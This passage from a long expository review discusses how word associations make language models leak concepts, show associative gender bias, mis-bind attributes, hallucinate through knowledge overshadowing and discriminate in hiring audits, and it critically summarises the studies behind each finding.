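| Someone else likes koalas | leakage disappears | no change | little change, if the mention still looks deliberate |
| The prompt gives an unrelated reason for mentioning koalas | no change | no change | leakage shrinks |

### Henry's koalas and Michael's food

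Chen and colleagues made the change in the first row. They put each of their 246 concepts into three configurations. The first uses pronouns that refer to the same person throughout ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"). The second repeats one name instead, and the third uses two different names ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama, one Qwen and one Mistral).

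When the names differed, every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50%, and four of the nine models leaked more than when the names matched. This is close to the even split that random variation would produce if the names made no difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that this "rules out" the profile explanation. Defending that explanation by supposing that Henry and Michael are brothers or friends, who often share tastes, would require two steps that the presence explanation doesn't need. The model would have to infer that Henry eats eucalyptus because he likes koalas, which doesn't follow, and then extend that inference to Michael.

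"Rules out" is still a little strong. The result shows that leakage does not require the concept to belong to the person asked about, but ownership could still add to the effect in some cases. Leak-Rate does not measure the strength of the pull, so the pull could be weaker in the prompts with different names even when the rates are equal. The control is also in some doubt. Chen and colleagues say it replaces "koalas" with "animals", but the templates they list drop the whole first sentence. If the models saw the shorter version, any other animal might have had some of the same effect, as in the original test by Gonen and colleagues.

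### Walking past a cosmetics store

The second experiment measures the size of the effect, using gender stereotypes instead of koalas. Chen and colleagues collected 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, including shops, sports, jobs and school subjects. In the direct version of a prompt, a person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect version, the concept is only part of the surroundings ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). In the controls, someone shops at "some store" or walks down the street. The models then had to state the person's likely gender.

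When the person only walked past something associated with women, or had similarly slight contact with it, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, the indirect version shifted answers 73% as much as the direct version. Chen and colleagues use the term "associative gender bias" for cases where a concept that the text does not attribute to a person pushes the answer about that person toward a stereotype. Tests of gender bias usually attach the stereotyped concept to the person, so they would miss this bias.

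The question itself might be to blame. A model that has to name a gender, and has read only about a cosmetics store, has nothing else to go on. But Chen and colleagues also took a measurement before any question about gender. They gave the four base models only the first sentence and recorded the probabilities of a female next word, such as "She", and of a male one, such as "He". The log-odds shift compares these with the control:

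shift = ln(P(female) / P(male)) after the concept − ln(P(female) / P(male)) after the control

Suppose that after "Someone was walking down the street." a model gives "She" a probability of 4% and "He" 8%. The log-odds are ln(0.04 / 0.08) ≈ −0.69. After "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." it gives each of them 6%, so the log-odds are ln(1) = 0. The shift is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which means that the odds of "She" against "He" have doubled. For a hardware store, the model gives "She" 3% and "He" 9%. The log-odds are now about −1.10 and the shift is −0.41. Because the stereotype for hardware stores is male, the sign is reversed before averaging, and this counts as a shift of 0.41 toward the stereotype. (All these probabilities are invented.)

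The actual shifts averaged 0.81 for the direct prompts, which multiplies the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2, and 0.66 for the indirect ones, which multiplies them by about 1.9. The indirect shift was 63% of the direct one in the Qwen model and 92% in the Mistral model. The indirect shift was toward the stereotype for 119 of the 124 concepts.

Some of the indirect prompts give more evidence about the person than a walk past a shop would. In one template, someone sees an online advertisement for the store, and in another, someone mentions a friend with a certain job. Advertisers choose their audience, and a friend is more likely than not to be of the same sex, so a small shift in the model's answers would be correct. Waiting for a bus in front of the store is a cleaner test, and separate results for each template would help.

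A careful guesser would react much more strongly to a person who shops at a cosmetics store every week than to one who waits for a bus outside, but these models barely distinguished the two. For male-associated concepts, two of the four models shifted more when the person merely encountered the concept than when the person engaged with it. The presence explanation predicts this pattern. For female-associated concepts, however, all four models shifted more when the person engaged with the concept, so they may also have made some inference about the person.

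The slight pull of gender-neutral concepts toward female words was between 0.11 and 0.23 in the indirect prompts. This bias makes the female shifts look somewhat too large and the male shifts too small, but the errors cancel in the averages above.

### How a model keeps track of who likes what

The models may be mixing up Henry and Michael. To avoid that, a model has to bind each attribute to the person it belongs to. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that a model gives each person an abstract label, puts the same label on that person's attributes, and answers a question about Henry by finding the attribute with Henry's label.

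Later work found that retrieval is messier. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it by copying activations, the numbers a model computes internally, from one run of a model into another. Suppose the first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers take the activations at the last token of the second text, from just before the model retrieves its answer, and insert them at the same point in the first run. The new answer reveals what kind of information they carried:

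- "Jam" means that they carried a position. Ann comes second in the second text, and the second person in the first text loves jam.
- "Ale" means that they carried Ann's name, which the model used to look up what Ann loves in the first text.
- "Pie" means that they carried a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The position mechanism works well for the first and last items of a list. In the middle of a 20-item list, it explained only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring positions. The other two mechanisms partly compensate for this. A formula combining all three reproduced that model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone reached 0.44, worse than assuming that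 every item is equally likely.

A model may represent the correct pairing internally even when it gives the wrong answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. The models' accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the correct action from a model's activations. On questions a model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random.

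When Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about a different noun, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so the probe was not just picking up words from the list. They also pushed the activations of eight models toward the probe's answer, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. So the information was present and could affect the output, but the model had not used it. However, the probe also failed on about two thirds of the errors, and in those cases the binding may have been lost.

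### Binding failure or a separate process

A binding failure cannot fully explain leakage. When given "He likes yellow. He works as a", the model still makes him a bus driver, even though the prompt mentions nobody else it could confuse him with. And if a model did mistakenly conclude that Michael likes koalas, that mistake alone would not explain why it says he eats eucalyptus.

A binding failure also seems unlikely in such a short text, which has two people, one stated preference and no filler. The errors in the binding experiments came from long lists or random text in between. A simple check would be to ask the same model who likes koalas and measure leakage only in the prompts where it correctly answers "Henry". If leakage is just as strong in those prompts, it occurs even when the model binds the preference to the right person.

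Experiments with pronouns give more direct evidence that several processes run at once. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used texts that refer to a technician as "they" and to a customer introduced later as "she". The model then has to choose a pronoun for the technician. Linking the pronoun to the right person gives "they", copying the latest pronoun gives "she", and following the stereotype of technicians gives "he". The researchers exchanged parts of the activations between runs and found traces of all three influences in every model they examined this way.

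Trinley and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds up the three influences to predict how ten models divide their probability between the pronouns. The similarity between its predictions and the models' own probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, which they describe as accounting for 91% to 99.5% of behaviour. The same formula with only correct binding in it already scores between 0.70 and 0.98, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Comparing versions of the formula is more informative. Removing the latest pronoun and the stereotype together usually worsened the predictions most, while removing correct binding made little difference.

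The customer's "she" is a case of mere presence, since it refers to someone else but still influences the answer about the technician. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a broader effect called contextual entrainment, in which any token that has already appeared in the prompt gets a higher score, even a random one. Meaning also affects how strong the effect is. Entrainment can be at most part of the explanation for leakage, because it makes the same token more likely to return, while leakage brings in new words such as "eucalyptus".

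Trinley and colleagues found that correct binding overlaps with the stereotype inside the model. They think both use the same attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 11 of these heads in a model with 1 billion parameters cut its accuracy at choosing the technician's pronoun from 94% to 16%. Blocking these heads to remove the stereotype could therefore damage correct binding too.

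Stereotypes can also interfere with binding. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, gave a model texts that stated the genders and jobs of two people. The model identified who had which gender more accurately when the jobs fitted the stereotype. A probe that read the bindings from the model's activations was biased in the same way, but much less. Gender bias here seems to act partly when the model connects a job with a person and partly when it turns that connection into an answer. The experiment used one model, based on Llama 2, so the proportions may well differ in current models.

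### Whether models assume that a mention matters

Using different names counts against the profile explanation, but it doesn't show whether a model is influenced by an association's mere presence or by its apparent relevance. Someone who reads "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" will probably wonder what Henry's koalas have to do with Michael, and an ending about eucalyptus would give the first sentence a purpose. Similarly, a writer who only wanted to say that someone was out walking would not need to mention the cosmetics store, so a reader may assume that the store is relevant.

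If models reason about mentions as people do, they should also draw other conclusions, such as those people draw from remarks too obvious to be worth making. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) gives the example "She ate there!" If the place is a restaurant, this adds nothing, so a listener may infer that the woman does not usually eat when she goes to one. People differ in how readily they make this inference.

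Language models have mostly been bad at inferring from a remark that what it describes is unusual. In *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner* (2024), Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg found no systematic inferences of this kind and attributed the apparent successes after worked examples to shallow pattern matching. Their test had only 24 items. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), Chi, Choi and colleagues used 858 items and compared ten models with 575 people. In one item, a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss and meant it, which suggests that Anahita's thanks are not usually sincere. The models that followed the same cues as people were mainly large ones that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

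Most of the models in the koala experiment are small and answered directly, so their leakage probably does not come from reasoning about why the writer mentioned koalas. This evidence is indirect, though. An inference from a pointless remark depends on how much a speaker should say, and a model could be bad at judging that but still process each sentence as if it were relevant. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests models trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, and they generally score above chance on the maxim of relevance. Models therefore seem to gain some sensitivity to relevance from very little text by current standards.

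Another version of the relevance explanation requires no reasoning about writers. In most texts, things mentioned early tend to matter later, and a model that has learned this will raise the probability of related words after any mention. This version is hard to distinguish from the presence explanation, and the two may be compatible, with the presence explanation describing what the model does and the relevance explanation describing why training produced that behavior. They can be distinguished only if the model reacts less to a mention that clearly has no bearing on what follows.

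The secret-word experiments of Holtzman and West provide some evidence on this. When they told the models to avoid any theme connected with the secret word, most steered their stories away from it. One model that had to hide "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. The reader then picked the right story only 25% to 27% of the time for three of the five main models, and 9% for GPT-5.4. In another version, the prompt told the model to focus on a different word. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, which is about chance, while the replacement word leaked at a rate of 71%.

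Both words were in the prompt, yet one had much more influence than the other, so what the prompt said about each word clearly mattered. But these were explicit instructions, and following an instruction to focus on a word is different from treating a passing mention as important without being told to.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would keep the concept and its position the same and change only the reason for mentioning it. One prompt could begin "This word was picked as a hint: koalas" and the other "This word was picked at random: koalas", both followed by "Michael's favorite food is". Each prompt would have a control with "tigers" in place of "koalas". The test should measure how far the log-odds shift from the control, for example those of "eucalyptus leaves" against "pizza".

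Suppose that replacing "tigers" with "koalas" raises these log-odds by 1.5 after "as a hint". If only presence matters, the shift after "at random" should also be about 1.5. If leakage depends entirely on assumed relevance, the shift should be close to 0. A shift of 1.2 would suggest that most of the effect comes from presence and that relevance adds the remaining 0.3.

The model may also ignore the words "at random" and treat the koalas as relevant, in which case the result would look like an effect of the word's mere presence. The experimenters should ask it separately whether the word contains any information about Michael, and examine the cases where it answers no. They should also give the prompts to people, who may be influenced by the koalas too. Another variation could add the phrase "hey, guess what" from Chi and colleagues, who found that such emphasis makes people read more into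 a remark. Emphasis on Henry's koalas should increase leakage if relevance is the cause, although it might also make the word more prominent.

Jhang's anchoring test, which uses both random and reliable sources, is close to this design. Qwen3-8B's answers followed even the random numbers, which fits the presence explanation. But the models whose answers did not follow those numbers may already have learned the correct answers. Prompts about Michael's favourite food would avoid this problem, since there is no fact about Michael for a model to have learned.

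## How strong associations produce false statements of fact

A language model that had to name a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this answer to introduce a common kind of hallucination. Hallucinations are fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported. Unlike the question about Michael's favourite food, this one has right and wrong answers, because North Korea does have famous singers, such as Hyon Song-wol.

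The mistake resembles the leakage in open-ended text, where "koalas" leads to "eucalyptus leaves", but here the words that influence the answer are relevant to the question. The answer should depend as much on "singer" as on North Korea, but "singer" has almost no effect.

### How common statements displace rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues had already named this effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). It can happen even if every statement in the training text is true. Suppose the text contains many sentences like "A famous leader in North Korea is Kim Jong Un" and a few like "A famous singer in North Korea is Hyon Song-wol". A model can complete most of them correctly by learning to follow the shared words with "Kim Jong Un". To complete the others correctly, it must also learn that "singer" changes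 the answer, and learning this lowers its loss less when such sentences are rare.

If there are P sentences about the leader for each one about the singer, a model that ignores the distinguishing word can do no better than give each name a probability equal to its share of the sentences. Its average loss on the name is then

loss = [P · ln((P + 1) / P) + ln(P + 1)] / (P + 1)

which is 0.45 when P is 5 and 0.056 when P is 100. This is all that the model can still gain by using the distinguishing word, so training pushes it toward the distinction about eight times less strongly at 100 to 1. In both cases, a model that has not learned the distinction will answer "Kim Jong Un" to both questions at temperature 0. It has then combined parts of two true statements into a false one.

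Zhang and colleagues looked for such imbalances in real training text using OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training text mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and never mentioned female ones. When they asked for black scientists, OLMo listed white and Asian ones, whom the training text mentioned 120,650 times, compared with 15,204 times for black scientists. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, its answer included Albert Einstein.

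These counts are only a rough guide. The list of female AI scientists also included Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman, so OLMo must have learned about at least one female AI scientist from text that the count missed. A handful of prompts is also too few to show how often overshadowing happens.

### Popularity, length and the hallucination rate

For their 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues defined three quantities. Relative popularity compares the number of statements in the common set, m, with the number in the rare set, n:

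P = m / n

Relative length compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes it, measured in tokens:

L = (length of shared part + length of distinguishing part) / length of distinguishing part

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "singer" and the other six words are shared. If every word is one token, L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The relative hallucination rate is

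R = HR / RR

where HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is how often it gives the common answer to the common question, where it is correct. If a model names Kim Jong Un in 36% of its answers about the singer and 90% of its answers about the leader, R is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4. The division corrects for how well the model has learned the common fact, because a model that hasn't learned it can hardly misapply it. R is not the share of wrong answers, though. A model that names some other politician as the singer is also wrong, but this doesn't raise R.

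In ordinary text, it is impossible to count every way of expressing a fact. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on fewer than 20 million tokens of artificial statements, made by drawing tokens at random, so that they could set P and L exactly. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and the model's size S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one at a time. In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

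R = α log(P / P_c)

R = β log(L / L_c)

R = γ log(S / S_c)

The Greek letters are the slopes of the fitted lines, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where the lines reach zero. With natural logarithms and the invented values α = 0.15 and P_c = 0.5, R would be 0.35 at a ratio of 5 to 1, 0.45 at 10 to 1 and 0.79 at 100 to 1. Each doubling of P adds about 0.10 to R, whether P rises from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100.

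Zhang and colleagues used these lines to predict R for models that they fine-tuned (trained further) on English sentences. In one task, a model learned that five unrelated events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and risked placing the sixth in Dubai too. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which is good for a law derived from random tokens. But these sentences were also artificial, with known values of P and L. Nobody can yet use the law to predict how often a model will be wrong about North Korean singers, because nobody can accurately measure P for that question.

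The law also has to break down at some point, since a logarithm grows without limit and R cannot sensibly exceed 1. In the invented example, it would reach 1 at a ratio of about 390 to 1. The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, also with random tokens, show the curve flattening well before that. These are some of their hallucination rates:

| Model | Parameters | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 |
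|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

For the smallest model, going from 25 to 50 added 18 percentage points and going from 50 to 100 added only 3.

### Whether larger models overshadow more

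R rose with model size, which is surprising because larger models usually make fewer factual errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to generalisation, arguing that a larger model is better at finding a pattern that covers many sentences and so applies it more readily to rare cases. Their 2024 experiments offer some support, because hallucination also increased when they raised weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorising individual examples.

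The paper's mathematical argument is weaker. It puts an upper limit on the model's error for the common statements, and this limit falls as the number of these statements or the length of their shared part increases. But lowering the upper limit on errors about the leader does not prove that there will be more errors about the singer. One term of the limit also shrinks with the square root of m rather than logarithmically.

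The size effect is also uneven in the table above. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the largest model does much worse than the smallest. At 100 to 1, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters has a higher rate than the one with 2.8 billion. Averaged over the four ratios, the rate rises from 77.3% for 160 million parameters to 78.4% for 1.4 billion and 82.1% for 2.8 billion. Most of the remaining increase, to 90.3% for Llama 2, comes with a change of model family, so something other than size may explain it.

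In a follow-up paper, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured overshadowing repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the rate of overshadowing rose to nearly 100% and then fell. At first, common statements account for most of the loss, so the model mainly learns those. Once it has learned them, rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the model begins to learn them too. Larger models started to overshadow earlier but recovered faster. More training data slowed the recovery.

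Large models would therefore look worse if compared early in training and could look better if compared later. This doesn't obviously explain the result of Zhang and colleagues, who say they trained their models until they converged, so the two findings remain somewhat at odds.

There are other reasons to doubt that the size effect extends to current models. DeepSeek-V3, which is no longer new, has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model used to derive the law. OLMo's training text has three trillion tokens, more than 150,000 times as many as the artificial data. A random token also has no meaning beyond the few statements it appears in, whereas "singer" occurs in many other texts, from which a model can learn what kind of person would be a correct answer.

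Overshadowing does occur in larger models. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely it is that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box is alive, it correctly answered 0%. When they described the box in more detail, so that "dead" was a smaller part of the question, it answered 50%, as in the thought experiment with a living cat. DeepSeek-V3 misattributed a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, the first author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. These are single examples, and later versions may well get them right. Popular facts can probably still displace rare ones in current models, but it doesn't seem safe to assume that the problem gets worse with every increase in size.

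### Finding the word that lost its influence

If a model makes an error because one word of the question has too little effect on its answer, finding that word and strengthening its effect may help. Zhang and colleagues do this with CoDA (contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge), which changes how the model picks the next token without retraining it.

CoDA first hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If they stay much the same, the hidden token was contributing little and may be overshadowed. Once it has found such a token, CoDA gives each possible answer y a new score:

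score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt without the token)

When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio", a Canadian. CoDA scores each answer by how much the word "African" raises its probability. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 40% and an African researcher 10% when the request includes that word, and 50% and 1% when it doesn't. Bengio's score is then ln(0.40 / 0.50) ≈ −0.22 and the African researcher's is ln(0.10 / 0.01) ≈ 2.30, so CoDA picks the African researcher even though Bengio is more probable.

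This could also favour an absurd answer whose probability rose from almost zero to very low. CoDA therefore considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, and it has a separate rule for tokens that pass this threshold only when the full prompt is present. An answer with just a hundredth of the top token's probability can still be chosen.

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% on three tests. These are percentage points, and each is the best result among the parts of a test and the two models, Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters:

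| Test | What the model has to do | Usual method | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow (Mistral) | recall the rarer of two artificial facts | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap (Llama 2) | end a proverb with an unusual word named in the prompt | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap (Llama 2) | answer from a text in which the true answer has been swapped for another | 8.5% | 26.8% |

On MemoTrap's questions about the history of science, Llama 2 gained only 5.5 points. More than half of the answers in the table were still wrong with CoDA. MemoTrap's proverbs and NQ-Swap measure whether a model follows the prompt over what it learned in training, not whether its answer is true. The model scores by ending "Actions speak louder than words" with "thoughts" when the prompt asks for that, or by repeating a false answer from a text in the prompt. This is the right behaviour for summarising a document, but it would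 be a fault if the document were wrong.

CoDA had little effect on Llama 2's general abilities, changing its accuracy on five standard tests by −1.8 to +2.2 points. But it needs an extra run of the model for each token it hides, and access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their best models.

### Watching an answer drift

CoDA compares a model's predictions, while *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the model for the point at which the wrong association takes over. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. At the position where the answer is about to begin, Bhatia and colleagues compare this vector after each layer with the vectors that the model uses to score words for output. The best-matching words indicate what the model favors at that layer. To connect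 these words to the prompt, they then replace the prompt token that most supports one of them and measure how far the probabilities of the others fall.

In one example, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to interpret the word "bank" in a context with a river. The best matches at layer 15 included "river" and "water", but by layers 23 and 27 they had shifted to "money" and "finance", and the model gave the answer that fits a financial bank. In another example, the prompt described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the words in the last layer centred on Elon Musk, whose name became far more probable than Ganor's.

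To follow the drift with a number, Bhatia and colleagues calculate a contextual alignment score at each layer:

CAS = alignment with concepts that fit the context / alignment with all the selected concepts

The alignment of a concept is the size of the cosine between its vector and the model's vector. The score is the share of the total alignment that belongs to the right concepts, here "river" and "water". If "river" has an alignment of 0.30 at one layer, "water" 0.20 and "money" 0.10, the score is 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83. If a later layer has "river" at 0.10, "water" at 0.05, "money" at 0.30 and "finance" at 0.15, the score is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Bhatia and colleagues mark where the score begins a lasting decline, where it first falls below 0.8 (they call this "semantic inversion") and where it becomes permanently low. "Inversion" is a misleading name, because at 0.79 most of the alignment is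 still with the right concepts.

The score in the last layer had a correlation of −0.86 with the rate of wrong answers. A strong correlation is unsurprising there, because the model computes its answer from the vector in that layer, so a low score is already close to being a wrong answer. Predicting wrong answers from an early layer would be better evidence. The score also can't be used to flag wrong answers to ordinary questions, since someone has to know in advance which concepts fit the context.

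Bhatia and colleagues attribute the drift to words that often occur together in training text. This explanation is plausible for the Musk example, but the traces show only where the drift happens, not which texts caused it. Their main comparison used models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters, so larger models may arrive at answers differently.

### Confident errors

Many methods for detecting hallucinations assume that a model is less certain when it makes something up. They might check whether the model repeats its answer when asked again, how probable its words are, or whether its activations look unusual. The standard measure of a detector, AUROC, is the probability that it scores a random wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a random correct one, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5.

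In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods detect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is right. They asked two models 12,293 questions about facts such as birthplaces. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name in the question to the place where the answer begins. They attributed the error to an association with the name if blocking this flow changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer.

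For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, detectors scored 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that involved a strong association with the name, and 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that depended little on the name. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse instead of answering wrongly, it refused in 82% of the cases without a strong association but only 33% of those with one.

Their opening example itself contains such an error. They describe "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as correct and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as a false statement produced by the same association. But Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.

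Association-driven errors made up about 16% of Llama 3's wrong answers. They accounted for 14% of all answers about well-known subjects, but 1% of those about the most obscure. People presumably ask more often about well-known subjects, so these errors matter more than their overall share suggests. However, the method may misclassify some errors. A strong dependence on the name shows that the model used what it had learned about the person, but not that a particular association misled it.

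To control the strength of the association, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained small models on some of these people and tested whether detectors could tell a learned fact from a guess about someone who was not in the training data. Some detectors did well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. Models that had learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often as ρ increased, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

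For real models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer occur together on Wikipedia:

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly two things are associated with a number, J, which is the number of articles that mention both divided by the number that mention at least one. If 1,000 articles mention one thing, 500 mention the other and 100 mention both, J is 100 / 1,400 ≈ 0.07. They sorted their questions into five groups by J. When J was higher, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models rated themselves as more confident and repeated the same answer more often, including when the answer was wrong. Most of the detectors of false answers that they tried on the two smaller models did barely better than chance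 in the group with the highest J.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. J between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, about eight times as high as for the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the association between the profession and the wrong society overrode the fact about Adve. But J between Adve's name and the wrong society was also higher, at 0.0006 compared with 0.0002 for the right one, so the profession may not have been the only cause. Comparing groups of questions has a similar weakness, because questions with a high J may also differ from the others in, for example, how famous their subjects are.

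A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows why confidence is a poor warning sign. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, and in part of the data a visible pattern predicts +1 correctly 99% of the time. The average label for inputs with that pattern is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a trained model that generalises well will predict about 0.98 for all of them, including ones it has never seen. A confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore cannot separate remembered cases from guesses.

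In this example, though, the guesses are right 99% of the time, so high confidence is reasonable. As with the Bayesian bus driver, the model should give the clue the right weight. It can use a surname that predicts birthplace well to guess where a stranger was born, but it should present the answer as a guess and should not let the surname override a fact it has learned about the person.

### Missing or displaced knowledge

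A model may name Kim Jong Un because it has learned nothing about North Korean singers, or because it has learned about them but the association with the country is stronger. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate these possibilities by rewording the question without adding hints. If the model answers at least one version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but says in at least one version that it is unsure, they count this as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

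The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough for them to miss the mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. With about ten versions of each question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, in which the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Another 36% were confabulations, in which the model lacked the knowledge, and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When some of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%.

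Seven methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Some difference is expected, because semantic illusions are by definition errors on questions that the model can get right. But the methods used only the original wording, so the label does help predict whether a low-compute correction will work.

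The labels are less reliable as evidence of what a model has learned. Kim and colleagues note that another rewording could always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge the model cannot access. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Real attempts are not independent, so luck matters less, but for the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings got a correct answer. A stricter test would require several correct answers.

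Other work distinguishes between having a fact and using it. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that models can fail to recall facts they have stored, and that reasoning before answering helps them recall those facts.

Awkward phrasing can cause a semantic illusion just as an association can, since it too can lead to a mistake that disappears when the question is reworded. Associations can also cause confabulations. The models that guessed a stranger's birthplace from a surname did not know the birthplace, so the association filled a gap rather than displacing a fact. To show that "North Korea" displaced a singer's name, a study would have to find that the model can name the singer when the question is worded differently, and that weakening the influence of "North Korea" lets the model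 name the singer when asked the original question.

The distinction affects which remedy can work, because a different wording or a method like CoDA can only recover knowledge that the model already has. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside information worked best on confabulations but corrected only about 20% of them, possibly because the added information often did not include the missing fact.

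## How names, origins and fame change judgments of people and their work

Researchers can't check a model's interview decisions against a list of correct answers, so they compare its decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Labour economists developed this method, called a correspondence audit, to detect discrimination by human employers.

### The same application under another name

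In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and 9.7% of those with distinctively White names. The researchers had invented the applicants and chosen their names, so a difference in qualifications could not explain the gap. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses this later design with 14 language models in place of the employers.

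They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. In most of the 24,024 pairs, both candidates got the same answer. Only the other pairs affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, then

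gap = (b − c) / number of pairs

For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test checks whether the split between b and c could be due to chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it gives 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186, and chance alone exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

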